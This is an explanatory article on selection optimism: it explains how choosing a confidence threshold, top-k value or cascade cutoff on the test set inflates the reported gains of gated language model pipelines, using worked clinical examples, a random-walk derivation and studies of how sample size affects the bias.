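# Choosing decision thresholds on the test set: how it inflates the reported gains of filtered and confidence-gated language model pipelines

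## Gated language model pipelines and how their gains are measured

A gated language model pipeline uses a confidence score to decide what to do with each of a model's answers. The score should be higher when the answer is more likely to be right. A rule called a gate keeps the answer if its score is at or above a threshold, and otherwise the pipeline withholds the answer or passes the case to a stronger model or a person. Developers build such pipelines where a wrong answer does more harm than a missing or slow one, as in clinical question answering. They usually report the benefit as a gain, which is accuracy with the gate minus accuracy without it.

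An obvious way to choose the threshold is to try many and take the one that scores best. If researchers use the same cases to choose the threshold and to calculate the published score, that score is too high on average, a bias known as selection optimism. An invented example will introduce the terms needed to explain how this happens.

A small model answers 200 multiple-choice clinical questions and gets 150 right, or 75%. It gives each answer one of six confidence scores. A larger model answers the same questions and gets 158 right, or 79%.

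| Small model's score | Answers | Small model right | Small model wrong | Large model right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 20 | 6 | 14 | 11 |
| 0.55 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 13 |
| 0.65 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 22 |
| 0.75 | 30 | 24 | 6 | 25 |
| 0.85 | 40 | 34 | 6 | 33 |
| 0.95 | 60 | 56 | 4 | 54 |
| All | 200 | 150 | 50 | 158 |

### What the gate does with a doubtful answer

The simplest gate withholds answers with low confidence scores. With a threshold of 0.70, the user sees the 130 answers that scored 0.75 or more, and the other 70 go to a clinician or come back as "no answer". Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, built such a gate around a small open model that mostly answered reading-comprehension questions. The model was right 81% of the time overall, and 95% of the time on the 62% of answers that passed the gate. The rest went to human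 reviewers. Of these, 43% were wrong, and they included most of the model's errors.

A cascade sends the low-scoring cases to a second model and uses that model's answer instead, often to save money. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (Burleigh, 2026) used cascades to grade students' explanations of their mathematics. The best cascade cost 76% less than the large model alone and agreed with human graders almost as well. Its Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, was 0.802, compared with 0.819 for the large model.

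Top-k gates filter the material a model receives rather than its finished answers. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search system finds documents and the pipeline adds the k highest-scoring passages to the model's prompt, so k acts as a threshold. Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, had medical experts judge the passages retrieved for 200 medical queries. Only 21.8% of the top 16 passages were relevant, and for 31% of the queries none were. As k increased, the passages slowly covered more of the necessary facts but also included more irrelevant text. The gains from retrieval can be small. Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Doesn't Help*, kept k at 5 in their main comparison and found that the best retrieval configuration usually scored within one or two points of no retrieval.

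The same idea works on candidate answers. *Deep Think with Confidence* (2025) samples many chains of reasoning for one question and lets only the most confident, for instance the top 10%, vote on the final answer. A threshold, a value of k and a percentage of chains are all settings that someone can choose by comparing results.

### Where the scores come from

*Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (Ren, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) compared 27 ways of scoring confidence and sorted them into three families. Token-level methods use the probability that the model assigned to its own output, such as the probability of the letter "B" on a multiple-choice question. Consistency methods put the same question to the model several times and score how often the answers agree. If seven of ten samples are "B", the score might be 0.7. Self-verbalized methods prompt the model to state its confidence. Burleigh,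 for example, prompted the model for the probability, from 0 to 100, that its judgment was correct.

Each has practical drawbacks. Burleigh notes that some commercial providers do not expose token probabilities, and that drawing ten samples multiplies the cost a cascade is meant to cut. Stated confidence takes little extra computation but is often coarse. One of Burleigh's small models used only three distinct values across 2,100 decisions, so a threshold could divide the cases in only two ways. Alves and Vermeersch counted eight distinct stated scores across 10,705 answers. They got better results from a small classifier trained to predict correctness from the model's internal state.

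There is no agreement on which kind of score is best. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) cites comparisons with opposite results and shows that the best score can depend on the method of measurement, even when the answers stay the same.

### Counting what the gate does

At a threshold of 0.70, the example's 200 answers fall into four cells.

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 114 | 16 | 130 |
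| Withheld | 36 | 34 | 70 |
| Total | 150 | 50 | 200 |

All the usual measures except AUROC come from these cells.

| Measure | Definition | Counts | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | kept answers as a share of all answers | 130 / 200 | 65.0% |
| Selective accuracy | right answers as a share of kept answers | 114 / 130 | 87.7% |
| Sensitivity | kept answers as a share of right answers | 114 / 150 | 76.0% |
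| Specificity | withheld answers as a share of wrong answers | 34 / 50 | 68.0% |
| Youden index | sensitivity plus specificity minus one | 0.76 + 0.68 − 1 | 0.44 |
| AUROC | share of right–wrong pairs in which the right answer has the higher score | 5,850 / 7,500 | 0.78 |

Some papers report selective risk, which is one minus selective accuracy. Sensitivity and specificity come from diagnostic testing, where sensitivity is the share of sick people whom a test flags. Here, sensitivity is the share of right answers that the gate keeps, and specificity is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. Treating the gate as a detector of errors swaps the two names but leaves the Youden index unchanged. The index is 0 for a gate that keeps right and wrong answers at equal rates and 1 for a gate that separates them perfectly.

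AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It compares each right answer's score with each wrong answer's, which gives 150 × 50 = 7,500 pairs here. The right answer has the higher score in 5,372 pairs, and the two tie in 956. Counting each tie as half a pair gives 5,850, and dividing by 7,500 gives an AUROC of 0.78. A score with no information about correctness would give 0.5.

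Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025), in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, tested nine models on 2,522 US medical licensing questions. GPT-4o answered 89% correctly. The AUROC for distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones was 0.70 using its stated confidence and 0.87 using its token probability. At the token-probability cut-off with the highest Youden index, sensitivity was 79% and specificity 87%, and 98% of the answers above the cut-off were right. Bentegeac and colleagues describe no separate set of questions for choosing that cut-off, so they apparently chose it on the same questions they used to report these results.

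A score with a good AUROC can still make a poor gate. Four of the scores that Alves and Vermeersch tested had the same AUROC, 0.80, but when the threshold was set so that 95% of kept answers were right, their coverage ranged from 9.0% to 22.7%. This happens because AUROC averages over the whole ranking, including the lower-ranked answers that a strict threshold discards.

### Two kinds of gain

In the example, a threshold of 0.80 keeps 100 answers, of which 90 are right. Selective accuracy is 90%, 15 points above the ungated model, but the pipeline has not answered any more questions correctly. It has withheld 40 wrong answers and 60 right ones, and the percentage rose because the denominator shrank from 200 to 100.

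The same arithmetic applies to published results. In *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification*, a model classified 966 of 1,000 scans correctly. The gate withheld 18 predictions, 12 of them wrong, which left 960 correct out of 982. Accuracy rose from 96.6% to 97.8%, but the number of correct predictions fell by six. The loss was much larger in *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (2026), where an agent turns clinical questions into database queries. Without a gate, the agent answered 84% of questions, and 48% of those answers were right. Under the strictest gate, it answered 3% of questions, and 95% of those answers were right. Per hundred questions, the number of right answers fell from about 40 to about three.

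Selective accuracy reported without coverage is close to meaningless, and comparing two models on it can mislead. In *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*, Freyer, Glauert and colleagues (2026) applied a single cut-off of 0.90 to 13 decision models, which return a probability for each option without writing text. Kev 4B, the least accurate model overall, was wrong on only 6 of its 199 kept answers (3.0%), while Solar Decide Flash was wrong on 96 of 752 (12.8%). Kev 4B looks safe partly because few of its answers reached 0.90.

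Jurayj, Cheng and Van Durme (2025), in *Is That Your Final Answer?*, point out that a system can maximise selective accuracy by hardly ever answering. They propose a score that gives one point for a right answer, zero for no answer, and a penalty for a wrong one. With a penalty of one point, the example's pipeline scores 100 with no gate, 108 at a threshold of 0.50 or 0.60, and 52 at 0.90, where its selective accuracy is highest.

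A cascade produces a different kind of gain, because every case still gets an answer and the denominator stays at 200. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models*, give its accuracy at threshold t in a form equivalent to this:

A(t) = A₁ + e(t) × [a₂(t) − a₁(t)]

A₁ is the small model's accuracy on all cases, and e(t) is the share of cases that score below t and are escalated. a₁(t) and a₂(t) are the accuracies of the small and the large model on those escalated cases. The formula takes the small model's accuracy on all cases, subtracts the contribution of its right answers on the escalated cases, and adds that of the large model's right answers on the same cases. At a threshold of 0.80, the cascade in the example escalates 100 of the 200 cases. The small model gets 60 of these right and the large model gets 71. The cascade's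 accuracy is therefore 0.75 + 0.50 × (0.71 − 0.60) = 0.805, or 161 right answers out of 200.

The cascade beats the small model only if the large model does better on the escalated cases, and it beats the large model only if the small model does better on the cases it keeps. The second condition is harder to meet. In the example, the small model gets 90 of the 100 cases it keeps right and the large model gets 87, so the cascade beats the large model by three answers.

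Such leads tend to be small in practice too. Rafe and Das used a small open model with an accuracy of 0.863 to sort requests into 150 categories, and escalated a quarter of its decisions to a commercial model, Jev. The cascade reached 0.927, which by the formula implies that Jev was roughly 25 points more accurate than the small model on the escalated quarter. Jev alone scored 0.913, so the cascade's advantage over it was 8 decisions in 600, with an interval from −0.7 to 2.8 points. They conclude that the cascade matched Jev at 43% of the cost rather than beating it.

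### Training, calibration and test data

Researchers divide labelled cases, which have known correct answers, into three sets. They use the training set to fit the parameters of a model or a confidence score, the calibration set (often called a validation or development set) to choose settings such as the threshold, and the test set to estimate how well the finished pipeline will do on new cases. Training cases are poorly suited to choosing a threshold because the model has already been fitted to their labels, so its scores look better on them than they will on new cases.

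MedQA, a public collection of US medical exam questions, comes already split into 10,178 training, 1,272 development and 1,273 test questions. Freyer and colleagues built their pipeline on the development questions, tested it on the test questions, and did not use test results to pick a cut-off. Kim and colleagues used their 200 annotated queries to find faults and train a passage filter, then measured the improved pipeline on 2,374 exam questions and two collections of clinical cases that they had not used to build it.

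A dataset's name does not always match its role. Alves and Vermeersch report their main results on the 10,705 answers they call their validation split, so those answers function as a test set. Calibration sets can be very small. *MoBayes* (2026) tunes a threshold for its clinical decision system on 50 cases, too few to set a separate threshold for each disease. A team that uses an off-the-shelf model needs no training data, so it may have only one set of labelled cases, like the 200 questions in the example, and be tempted to use it for both calibration and testing.

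### The threshold sweep

Trying many thresholds costs almost nothing. Burleigh had both the small and the large model score all 2,100 decisions, and could then compute the result of any cascade without another model call, for every threshold from 0.01 to 0.99. This is a threshold sweep. For the 200 clinical questions it looks like this:

| Threshold | Kept | Coverage | Right among kept | Selective accuracy | Youden index | Cascade accuracy |
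|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 200 | 100% | 150 | 75.0% | 0.00 | 75.0% |
| 0.50 | 180 | 90% | 144 | 80.0% | 0.24 | 77.5% |
| 0.60 | 160 | 80% | 134 | 83.8% | 0.37 | 79.0% |
| 0.70 | 130 | 65% | 114 | 87.7% | 0.44 | 80.0% |
| 0.80 | 100 | 50% | 90 | 90.0% | 0.40 | 80.5% |
| 0.90 | 60 | 30% | 56 | 93.3% | 0.29 | 80.0% |
| 1.00 | 0 | 0% | 0 | – | 0.00 | 79.0% |

The best threshold depends on the metric. Selective accuracy peaks at 0.90, the Youden index at 0.70 and cascade accuracy at 0.80. Cascade accuracy barely changes across these thresholds, with 161 right answers at 0.80 and 160 at both 0.70 and 0.90. Sweeps over k can be just as flat. On a clinical question task, *heiDS at ArchEHR-QA 2025* (2025) reports overall scores of 0.35 for k = 10, 0.35 for k = 15, and 0.36 for the best rule that varies k from query to query.

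Every row is correct as a description of these 200 questions. *Evidential Uncertainty in Blood-Smear Image Classification* presents its own sweep this way, as a retrospective assessment rather than a test of a threshold fixed on independent data. A problem arises when one row is used to estimate the pipeline's performance on the next 200 questions. A team that settled on 0.80 before grading any answers can report 80.5% as its estimate. It is less clear that another team can report the same figure if it chose 0.80 because that threshold came out best in the last column, by one question. That team used the same questions to choose the threshold and to measure performance.

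## Why the best threshold on the test set overstates the gain

The team that chose 0.80 from the sweep wants to know how accurate its cascade will be on new questions. It measured 80.5% accuracy on 200 questions, and another 200 would have given slightly different accuracies at every threshold. Because each accuracy is partly luck, choosing the highest tends to select a threshold that was lucky on these questions, and that luck will not carry over to new ones.

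### Selection optimism and threshold regret

Let R(s) be setting s's score on the test set, and let T(s) be its true score, the average it would get on an unlimited supply of new cases from the same population. The team sees R(s) for every setting it tries but never sees T(s). Let c (for chosen) be the setting with the highest R(s), and let b (for best) be the setting with the highest T(s). These may be different settings.

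Suppose the team later grades many thousands of new questions and finds that the cascade answers 79.3% correctly at the chosen threshold of 0.80. The best threshold would have been 0.70, at which it answers 79.8% correctly.

| Quantity | Symbol | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Reported score at the chosen setting | R(c) | 80.5% |
| True score at the chosen setting | T(c) | 79.3% |
| True score of the best setting | T(b) | 79.8% |

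Selection optimism, R(c) − T(c) = 1.2 points here, is an error in the published number. Threshold regret, T(b) − T(c) = 0.5 points here, is performance that the pipeline's users lose whether or not anyone publishes a number.

Regret is never negative, because no setting has a higher true score than the best one, but optimism can be negative on a particular test set. If the 200 questions happen to be unusually hard, even the highest score in the sweep may be lower than that setting's true score. Selection inflates scores on average over many possible test sets.

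Scoring the chosen threshold on fresh data removes the optimism but not the regret. Van Hasselt (2013), in *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value*, considers choosing a setting on one sample and scoring it on an independent sample. The average score then falls short of T(b) by the average regret, which is positive whenever an inferior setting has some chance of being chosen.

### From unbiased scores to a biased maximum

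The argument that optimism is positive on average has three steps.

1. If a team fixes a setting before it sees the test results, that setting's test score is right on average. It may come out high or low on one test set, but over many test sets the average of R(s) is T(s).
2. The team reports the highest score. On every test set, then, R(c) is at least as high as R(b), the score that the truly best setting got on the same cases.
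3. If one quantity is never below another, its average is not below the other's average either. The average of R(c) is therefore at least the average of R(b), which is T(b), and T(b) is at least T(c).

In symbols, with E for the average over test sets:

E[R(c)] = E[max R(s)] ≥ max E[R(s)] = T(b) ≥ E[T(c)]

The population determines b, so b is fixed in advance even though nobody knows which setting it is. The test set has no influence on b, so b's score there is as unbiased as that of any other fixed setting. The chosen setting c changes from one test set to the next because it is whichever setting scored highest on that test set.

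The inequality also implies that, on average, the reported score is at least as high as the true score of the best available setting, so finding a good threshold cannot explain the excess. It follows that average optimism is at least as large as average regret.

Van Hasselt proves the central inequality and shows that the maximum is biased upwards if an inferior threshold has any chance of beating the best one on the test set, or if two equally good thresholds can get different scores. The paper sets up the problem with independent quantities, but its proof does not use independence. The result therefore also holds for a threshold sweep, where the scores are strongly related because every threshold is scored on the same 200 questions.

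The first step holds exactly for overall accuracy, which is an average over cases. It also holds for selective accuracy at a fixed threshold, as long as the gate keeps at least one answer. It holds only approximately for Cohen's kappa.

This effect has been described in several fields under different names. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, described it in decision analysis, where the option with the highest estimated value tends to turn out worse than estimated. If three options each have a true value of zero, and their estimates are independent and normally distributed around that value with a standard deviation of one, the highest estimate averages 0.85. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, call it the winner's curse. They chose from up to 340 modelling pipelines for each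 life outcome they predicted, and used separate data to select the best pipeline and to score it. In diagnostic testing, *A tailored fit that doesn’t fit all* calls it threshold overfitting.

The same problem arises when a team picks the threshold that saves the most computation while still meeting an accuracy target. In *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (2026), the target for a gate was to retain at least 98% of accuracy. Among thresholds whose true retention is near 98%, this rule accepts those that measure above the target by chance and rejects those that measure below it by chance. The paper points out that its rule picks the place where measured retention has only just crossed the target, which is the least favourable point at which to reuse an estimate. It calls its reported retention "mildly optimistic" and adds that the size of the bias cannot be determined from 400 prompts without a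 separate set for choosing the threshold.

### A gain that cannot be negative

Most sweeps include a row for no gate. If the team reports the highest overall accuracy in the table, the reported gain, R(c) − R(no gate), is zero or more on every test set, because no gate was one of the candidates.

Choosing the best threshold on the test set overstates the gain regardless of the gate's quality, even if the confidence scores are random numbers. If a gate does harm at every threshold, its true gain is negative, but the team would never report a negative gain. They would sometimes find no threshold that appeared to help and report a gain of zero. Otherwise, they would pick a threshold at which chance hid the harm.

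The sweep in the clinical example also includes a threshold of 1.00, at which the cascade escalates everything and so matches the large model. Because the best threshold was chosen from this sweep, the cascade's lead over the large model, three answers out of 200, could not have been negative either.

Van Hasselt concludes that when the best of several configurations beats a baseline, this does not show that any of them would beat it consistently. *BRIDGE* (Sunaryono, 2026), which concerns updates to models already in use, states the inequality in terms of gains over the current model. On average, the highest observed gain is at least as large as the largest true gain among the candidates. A threshold fixed beforehand can do worse on the test set than using no gate, so a win with it is some evidence of a real gain.

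The gain is overstated even more with selective accuracy, because the strictest thresholds keep very few answers. Suppose a model is right 75% of the time and its confidence scores are all different but unrelated to correctness. The answer with the highest score has a 75% chance of being right, and if it is, a threshold just below that score gives a selective accuracy of 100% on that one answer. The reported gain is then about 25 points, although the true gain is zero. Requiring a minimum coverage would rule out this threshold, but the highest selective accuracy among the remaining thresholds would still be biased upward.

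### A useless gate, worked in full

A cascade gives a cleaner example because every case gets an answer. Suppose the small and large models are equally accurate in the long run. On 180 of the 200 test cases, they are both right or both wrong. On the other 20, exactly one model is right. Each model is equally likely to be the right one, and the small model's confidence is unrelated to which one it is. No two cases have the same confidence score, and the team tries a threshold in every gap between neighbouring scores.

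When the threshold is below all the scores, the cascade escalates nothing. As the threshold rises past each case in turn, that case moves from the small model to the large one. If the models are both right or both wrong on that case, the cascade's accuracy stays the same. If only one is right, the cascade gains or loses one right answer, with equal probability.

After k of the 20 disagreements, the net gain Xₖ is the sum of k steps, each +1 or −1 with probability one half, so it follows a simple symmetric random walk. The walk starts at X₀ = 0, where the cascade never escalates, and ends at X₂₀, where it always does. If the large model is right on the first two disagreements, wrong on the third, right on the fourth and fifth, and wrong on the sixth, the walk goes 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 2. If it never rises above 3 after that, the team picks a threshold just past the fifth disagreement and reports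 three extra right answers.

The true gain is zero at every threshold, because escalating a case only replaces one answer with another that is equally likely to be right. The team reports M, the highest point the walk reaches.

The average of M follows from the reflection principle, which Zitkovic (2014), in *The Simple Random Walk*, proves by counting paths. Write X for the final position X₂₀ and take some level l of at least 1. Every walk that reaches l ends above it, on it or below it. Take a walk that reaches l and ends below, and reverse every step after it first gets there. The result is a walk that ends above l by the same distance. Reversing the same steps again restores the original, so the two groups pair off exactly and are equally likely. Any walk that ends on or above l must have reached it, so

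P(M ≥ l) = P(X = l) + 2P(X > l) = P(X ≥ l) + P(X ≥ l + 1)

The average of a whole number that is never negative equals the probability that it is at least 1, plus the probability that it is at least 2, and so on. Adding up P(X ≥ l) from l = 1 gives the average of X with negative values counted as zero. By symmetry this is half the average distance from zero, or E|X| / 2. Adding up P(X ≥ l + 1) gives the same sum without its first term, P(X ≥ 1). Therefore

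E[M] = E|X| − P(X > 0)

The probability that the walk ends at zero is the number of ways to take ten steps up and ten down, 184,756, divided by the 1,048,576 possible walks, or 0.176. For an even number of steps, the average distance from zero at the end is the number of steps times this probability, or 20 × 0.176 = 3.52. The walk is equally likely to end above or below zero, so the probability of ending above is (1 − 0.176) / 2 = 0.41. The average maximum is the average distance minus this probability, or 3.52 − 0.41 = 3.11 cases. Out of 200 cases, that is a reported gain of 1.6 points when the true gain is zero.

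Now suppose the team considers only two settings, never escalating and always escalating. It reports X if X is positive and zero otherwise. The average of that is E|X| / 2 = 1.76 cases, or 0.9 points. The same formulas give the whole distribution of reported gains:

| Reported gain, in cases | In points | Every threshold tried | Only "never" and "always" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 17.6% | 58.8% |
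| 1–2 | 0.5–1.0 | 32.0% | 16.0% |
| 3–4 | 1.5–2.0 | 24.0% | 12.0% |
| 5–6 | 2.5–3.0 | 14.8% | 7.4% |
| 7–8 | 3.5–4.0 | 7.4% | 3.7% |
| 9 or more | 4.5 or more | 4.1% | 2.1% |

A team that tries every threshold reports a positive gain on 82% of test sets and a gain of at least 2.5 points on about a quarter of them. Apart from rounding, each positive row in the table is twice as likely with the full sweep as with two settings. This follows from the reflection principle. For every walk that ends above a given gain, another reaches that gain and then falls back below it, and the full sweep lets the team choose the threshold at that second walk's peak.

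A more careful team might compare the cascade with whichever single model did better on the test set. The cascade with the useless gate still gets more cases right, by an average of 3.11 − 1.76 = 1.35 cases, or 0.7 points.

Real cascades can come close to these conditions. In *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, Do Rosario and Atef (2026) paired two models of nearly equal accuracy. Only one model was right on 75 of the 495 claims, with one model right on 41 of them and the other on 34. They found that escalating claims at random did as well as escalating the same share by confidence.

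The same bias affects a gate that does help. Suppose a team compares one threshold with no gate. The gate changes whether the answer is correct in 10 of 200 cases, and each change has a 60% chance of being for the better, so the true gain is two cases. The team adopts the gate unless it scores below no gate, so it adopts the gate on 83% of test sets. Across all test sets, counting a rejected gate as zero gain, the reported gain averages 2.47 cases and the true gain averages 1.67. The average optimism is the difference, 0.80 cases. The average regret is 0.33 cases, because the team sometimes rejects a useful gate.

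### The objection that one parameter cannot overfit

A team can overfit a decision threshold by choosing the value that scores best on the test set, even though the threshold is a single number and the language model does not change during the search. People more often associate overfitting with a model that has thousands of adjustable weights and has memorised its training data.

The bias comes from comparing scores and keeping the highest, so it can arise even when the model's weights stay fixed. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026) make this point about prompts in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, writing that the phenomenon "does not depend on model training". If a researcher tries several equally good prompts on one labelled dataset, the scores will differ by chance, and the researcher will tend to pick a prompt that scored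 well by luck.

Tuning a single threshold can involve many comparisons. With 200 different confidence scores, one threshold can divide the test set in 201 ways. Even two candidates are enough to cause a bias, as the choice between "never" and "always" showed, and that choice does not use the confidence scores.

For the same reason, scoring each prompt with a classifier trained only on other prompts does not remove the bias. *When Self-Consistency Hurts* scored prompts this way but then chose and evaluated the threshold on the same pool of scores, so the bias remained. A blog post with runnable code, *Unbiased performance estimates for your classifiers*, shows similarly that tuning settings by cross-validation and reporting the best cross-validated score gives an optimistic result on data where the true performance is 0.5.

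A sweep over 200 thresholds offers far fewer chances for a lucky score than 200 unrelated pipelines would, because neighbouring thresholds treat almost all cases alike and their scores rise and fall together. The bias can be too small to matter. Burleigh chose cascade thresholds on the full evaluation set, checked them by cross-validation and found a difference of less than 0.005 in kappa. But the size of the bias depends on the number of cases and the breadth of the search, so this result gives no reason to expect that other one-threshold pipelines are equally safe.

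### Other reasons a reported score may be too high

Fixing the threshold before seeing any test results completely removes selection optimism, but several other faults can still make a published score misleading.

Training-data contamination means that the test questions, perhaps with their answers, were in the model's training data, so it does better on them than on new questions, with or without a gate. The effect on the gain is hard to predict, since a cascade has less to improve if its small model has memorised the answers. To deal with threshold selection, Do Rosario and Atef choose each threshold on claims other than the ones it is applied to. They treat contamination separately, warning that neither model can be assumed free of it when the benchmark has been public for years. A team could write 200 new questions that no model has seen and still overstate its gain by choosing the threshold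 on them.

Other kinds of leakage give the pipeline information it would not have in use. Sunaryono's examples are records from one patient falling on both sides of a data split and later information reaching an earlier stage. *On the Use of Unrealistic Predictions in Hundreds of Papers* (2021) examines a case that seems much closer to threshold selection. In the studies it criticises, each item can have several labels, and a threshold would normally decide how many to predict. One influential study instead assumed that the number of true labels was known for every test item. In effect, this is a top-k gate with the correct k taken from the answers for each case. A threshold chosen on the test set, by contrast, is a single value for all cases, and the finished pipeline can use it on new ones. Some authors use "leakage" broadly enough to include choosing settings on the test set, so a paper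 that reports no leakage may or may not have ruled out selection optimism.

Distribution shift is a change in the population. T(s) describes new cases of the same kind as the test cases, but a pipeline tested on exam questions may be used on patients' own questions. Performance can then fall, or occasionally rise, even if the team chose the threshold correctly. *ShiftGuard* (2026) selects thresholds for image classifiers on a separate calibration set, with a statistical guarantee. It states that the guarantee requires calibration and future cases to come from the same population and does not cover arbitrary shift. Selection optimism occurs even without shift. In the useless-gate example, the next 200 cases come from the same population as the test cases, and the gain still disappears.

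An oracle threshold is a best case that authors openly label as one. *Harnessing Reasoning Trajectories for Hallucination Detection via Answer-agreement Representation Shaping* (2026) defines its oracle benchmark as the lowest error rate that any threshold could achieve if the true probabilities were known. That corresponds to T(b) and serves as a reference point in a proof. (The word has another use in work on cascades, where Do Rosario and Atef calculate an upper limit from an oracle that escalates exactly the claims the small model gets wrong.) Authors who compute a best case from test data and label it as such do not mislead readers about how they chose the threshold. But the figure they report is R(c), which on average is at least as high as T(b), so it is likely to overstate even the best result any threshold could achieve.

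## What determines the size of the bias

In the useless-gate example, the two models disagreed on 20 of 200 cases, and a team that tried every threshold reported an average gain of 1.6 points when the true gain was zero. The bias could have been much smaller or larger with a different test set, a different measure or a wider search.

### Test-set size and the shape of the curve

The random-walk formula works for any number of disagreements. If the models always disagree on 10% of cases, the formula gives these averages:

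| Test cases | Disagreements | Average reported gain, in cases | In points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 1.4 | 2.75 |
| 200 | 20 | 3.1 | 1.56 |
| 500 | 50 | 5.2 | 1.03 |
| 2,000 | 200 | 10.8 | 0.54 |
| 20,000 | 2,000 | 35.2 | 0.18 |

With m disagreements, the average gain is close to √(2m/π) − ½ cases. The number of spurious right answers therefore grows only with the square root of the test set's size. As a share of the n cases, it shrinks like 1/√n, so halving the bias takes about four times as many cases.

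The bias also grows with the disagreement rate. In *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, the gate chooses between a model's single answer and a vote over five sampled answers. Across eight tests of 200 prompts each, exactly one of the two was right on 8% to 22.5% of prompts. A useless gate would show an average gain of 1.4 points at the lowest rate and 2.4 points at the highest.

All thresholds in the useless-gate example have the same true accuracy, so any of them can score highest by luck. If the true curve has a clear peak, most thresholds become unlikely to score highest as the test set grows. For example, a threshold that is truly 2 points worse than the best one, and gives different results on 10% of cases, outscores it on about 16% of test sets with 200 cases but only 0.2% of test sets with 2,000.

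A threshold near the peak is almost as accurate as the best one, so it can still score highest by chance on a test set large enough to rule out worse thresholds. Suppose that moving the threshold away from the peak, past a share x of the cases, lowers accuracy by 0.25x², so that moving it past 20% of the cases lowers accuracy by one percentage point. Only the cases between the two thresholds can make their scores differ. If the models disagree on 10% of those, chance typically shifts the difference by √(0.1x/n), where n is the number of test cases. With 200 cases, the true loss and the typical chance difference are equal at x = 0.20, where both are 1 point. With 1,600 cases, they are equal at x = 0.10, where both are 0.25 points.

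When the curve has a clear peak, the error in the peak's estimated location shrinks like n^(−1/3) as the number of cases n grows, while the bias and the threshold regret both shrink like n^(−2/3). Eight times as many cases therefore halve the range of thresholds that could plausibly score best by chance, and cut the bias and the regret to a quarter. On a flat curve, the same increase would leave about 35% of the bias.

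*Cube Root Asymptotics* (Kim and Pollard, 1990) develops the general theory of this behaviour for quantities estimated by maximising a score over a sample. *Nonparametric Methods for Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (Hsieh and Turnbull, 1996) shows that two common ways of estimating the cut-off with the highest Youden index converge more slowly than 1/√n, according to *Semiparametric Inference of the Youden Index and the Optimal Cutoff Point* (Yuan, Li and Wu, 2020).

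*Regret Analysis in Threshold Policy Design* (Crippa, 2024) studies rules that treat everyone whose score on an index exceeds a threshold, where policymakers choose the threshold that did best in an experiment. Regret is the expected benefit lost by using that threshold instead of the one that is best for the whole population. If the curve of expected benefit against threshold is smooth, its slope is zero at the peak, so the loss from a slightly wrong threshold is about half the curvature times the square of the error. Regret therefore shrinks faster than the error. With n people in the experiment, the error shrinks at the rate n^(−1/3) and regret at the rate n^(−2/3).

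These rates do not hold in every case. Crippa notes that earlier work gave a slower rate for regret, 1/√n, because it allowed for extreme cases such as a treatment effect that jumps at some value of the index. The rates also apply only when the index varies continuously, which excludes a model that states only three distinct confidence values, as one of Burleigh's did. With such a model, the team chooses among a handful of fixed settings, and the bias depends on how close the settings' true scores are to each other.

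A better method of choosing the threshold helps only if the team can assume more about the curve. For a threshold that separates two classes, Merkl and Mohammadi (2007) proved in *Optimal third root asymptotic bounds in the statistical estimation of thresholds* that no method can beat the cube-root rate when the only assumption is that the score densities have continuous slopes. Crippa assumes extra smoothness, replaces the hard cut-off with a gradual one during the search, and reduces regret to n^(−4/5). On data from a job-training experiment, the ordinary method's threshold would treat 83% of unemployed workers, and the smoothed method's would treat 79%.

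At the cube-root rate, halving the typical error in a cut-off takes eight times as many cases, so small studies of the same test can easily choose very different cut-offs. *Confidence intervals and sample size planning for optimal cutpoints* cites a review of the Beck Depression Inventory questionnaire in which 27 studies found 17 different optimal cut-offs between 7 and 27. One study had only 112 participants, six of them positive. Differences between the populations may explain some of the spread. The usual way to estimate this uncertainty is the standard bootstrap, which redraws cases from the sample and repeats the choice, but *Bootstrap-Based Inference for Cube Root Asymptotics* (2017) points out that it misestimates the uncertainty of estimators that converge at this rate, even in large samples.

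A curve with a clear peak gives less optimism than a flat one, but some regret. A flat curve gives no regret because every threshold is equally good.

### A check by simulation

Yuan and colleagues simulated a continuous score in two groups, chose the cut-off with the highest Youden index on each simulated sample, and compared that index with the true value at the best cut-off. From their percentages, the average excess over 1,000 runs was:

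| True index at the best cut-off | 50 cases per group | 100 per group | 200 per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.053 | 0.035 |
| 0.4 | 0.066 | 0.042 | 0.027 |
| 0.6 | 0.053 | 0.032 | 0.022 |
| 0.8 | 0.036 | 0.023 | 0.016 |

As the groups grew from 50 to 200 cases, the excess fell to between 41% and 44% of its starting value. A 1/√n rate would give 50% and an n^(−2/3) rate 40%, so the simulation is closer to the n^(−2/3) rate that theory predicts for a clear peak. Selection optimism is somewhat larger than the excess, because the true value at the chosen cut-off is on average below the best true value.

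The bias is proportionally larger when the true score is low. With 50 cases per group, estimates of a true index of 0.2 averaged 0.28, which is 40% too high. For a true index of 0.8, the estimates averaged less than 5% too high.

The bias also depends on how evenly the cases are split between the two groups, which for a gate are the right and wrong answers. The clinical example in the first section had groups of 150 and 50. With that split and a true index of 0.4, Yuan and colleagues found an average excess of 0.053, compared with 0.042 when 200 cases were split evenly. A more accurate model therefore makes a gate harder to evaluate by the Youden index, because it leaves fewer wrong answers for estimating specificity.

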